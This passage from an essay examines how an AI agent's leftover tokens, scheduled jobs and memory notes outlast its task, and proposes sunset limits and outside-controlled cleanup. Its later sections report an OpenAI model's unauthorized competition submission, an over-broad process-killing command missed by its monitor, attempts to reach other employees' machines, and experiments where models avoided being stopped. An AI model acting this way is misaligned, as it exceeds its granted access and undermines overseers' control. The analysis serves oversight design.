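Before the agent stops, it sets up a nightly job that compares the day's invoices with the payments received, in case the fault returns. The job needs its own access, so the agent creates a second token, valid for 90 days. It also saves notes on the billing program in a memory store so that later agents needn't work it out again. The job writes its findings to a report, and within a few weeks the accounts department is using that report to close the monthly books.

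| What remains | What ends it | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Finishing, or the four-hour limit | Nobody | It has already stopped |
| The second token | Its expiry date, or earlier cancellation | Nobody at expiry; the engineer to cancel it sooner | It lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| The nightly job | Removal from the timetable | The engineer | It starts every night, even after its token has lapsed |
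| The memory store | Deletion, or a rule on how long to keep notes | Whoever runs the store | Later agents read notes that may be out of date |
| The report | A decision to withdraw or replace it | The engineer, after asking the accounts department | It stops changing in January but remains readable |

If the nightly job takes four minutes, it runs for about 24 hours a year, eight times as long as the agent spent on the bug. It costs almost nothing, so nobody looking for savings would find it.

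The token is the only leftover that expires on its own. On 3 January the job loses its access while the accountants are closing December's books. If it doesn't produce an error message, the accountants will see a report with no new mismatches and conclude that all is well. When they do notice the problem, they will ask the engineer to fix it. She can issue another 90-day token in a minute, and has good reason to because people are waiting. She and the accountants may not think to ask whether the accounts department should rely on a test that an agent wrote for a fault it had already corrected.

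The agent finished on the first afternoon under the task test. Under the need test, the original need has gone and a new one has appeared, as happened with SEMATECH. The accountants may well need a daily comparison of invoices and payments. If so, the engineer should convert the job into a proper service that has a named owner, a token that can only read the two lists, and a warning on the report whenever the data are more than a day old.

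If they don't need it, she should first tell the readers and agree on a last date, then remove the job from the timetable, cancel the token, delete the notes and mark the report as closed. Canceling the token first would secure the system fastest, but it would leave the accountants with a report that looks current but is out of date.

The engineer could have avoided most of this trouble by allowing the agent to create only jobs with an end date, say thirty days away, and having the system send her a question on the twenty-fifth day about whether to keep the job. She would still have had to answer with some care, but the question would have reached her while she remembered why the job existed.

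The agent could also clean up after itself, but it could delete a job that somebody else set up. In one of the minor incidents that OpenAI's monitor missed during testing, the model tried to clear many stuck processes on a machine with a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out before it did anything. It is safer to have the agent list everything it creates as it goes, and to let a simple program remove only the items on that list.

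### Evidence of leftover access

Leftover access is a recognized problem in ordinary computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a catalog of security controls, one of which works like a sunset clause. Under it, systems automatically disable temporary and emergency accounts after a period that each organization chooses. The control shows that the people who write security standards expect such accounts to be forgotten, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

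In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to the Russian state had guessed the password of an old account in a test environment. From there they took over an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems, although the testing had presumably ended. They used that access to read the email of senior executives.

Michael Meli, Matthew McNiece and Bradley Reaves measured a related problem in *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019). They searched public code on GitHub for keys and passwords published by mistake and found them in more than 100,000 projects. Most of the keys they tracked were still public two weeks later. They did not test the keys, so some may no longer have worked. The result suggests that owners are slow to notice exposed credentials even when anyone can read them, and a forgotten token on a private server attracts less attention.

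None of this work counted AI agents or measured how often an agent's access outlasts its task. OpenAI's post describes individual failures but doesn't total the tokens, jobs or files its model left behind. It does include one clear example of a leftover that stayed in use after it was closed. The company quickly closed the model's unauthorized submission to the speedrun, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, taking the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of the entries that built on it came from another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the submission.

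An agent probably leaves more behind than a person doing the same work because it works faster and more often. If an engineering team gives agents twenty tasks a week and one task in ten leaves behind a scheduled job with no end date, the team will have about a hundred such jobs after a year. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but a company could find its own by comparing its list of scheduled jobs with its list of open tasks.

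### What carries over from human bodies

Outsiders come to depend on temporary AI systems in almost the same way they depend on temporary organizations. The accountants need the report, and host governments need the schools run by the UN agency for Palestine refugees, because both arranged their work around something that was supposed to be temporary. The stakes are far smaller for the accountants.

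Renewal takes even less effort for software than for committees. A cabinet secretary has to sign a committee's charter, while an engineer only has to click a button, and a refresh token needs no person. OpenAI's monitor improves on this by stopping the run until the user looks at it. However, the user who decides whether to continue normally started the task and wants the result, much like an agency renewing its own committee. A colleague who hadn't set the task might refuse more often.

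The third parallel is that closing is often nobody's job. In the example, the engineer's task was to get the bug fixed, which she had done by the afternoon of 5 October. No one had told her to remove the timetable entry, and she would have received no credit for doing so.

Explanations based on careers and salaries may not apply to AI agents. Members of a commission can lose income, staff and standing when it closes, and some of them will lobby against closure. An agent has no salary or pension to protect, which removes a reason to continue, but it also has no next job to go to, as a film crew does, which removes a reason to stop. The people around the agent may still have an interest in keeping it running. The company that supplies it usually charges by use and earns more from longer runs, and a manager may enjoy being in charge of many agents.

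Closing an AI agent is also easier to undo than closing the agencies that Carpenter and Lewis studied. An operator who saves an agent's notes and settings can stop it today and restart it next week with little effort, so uncertainty about whether it is still useful is a weak reason to leave it running. This holds only if the operator keeps the saved notes and settings and nobody has come to depend on the agent.

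Drexler's claim that a bounded system gains nothing by continuing is harder to rely on now than in 2019, since agents today have long tasks and stored memories. In some experiments, AI models have acted to avoid being stopped before they finished their work. An agent may also react badly to a limit without trying to avoid being stopped. When OpenAI's model noticed that a computing resource it had been using was gone, it began connecting to its user's other machines and tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. That model might treat an expired lease as another obstacle to its task. The clock, the list of tokens and the power to renew them therefore belong in a system that the agent can't change.
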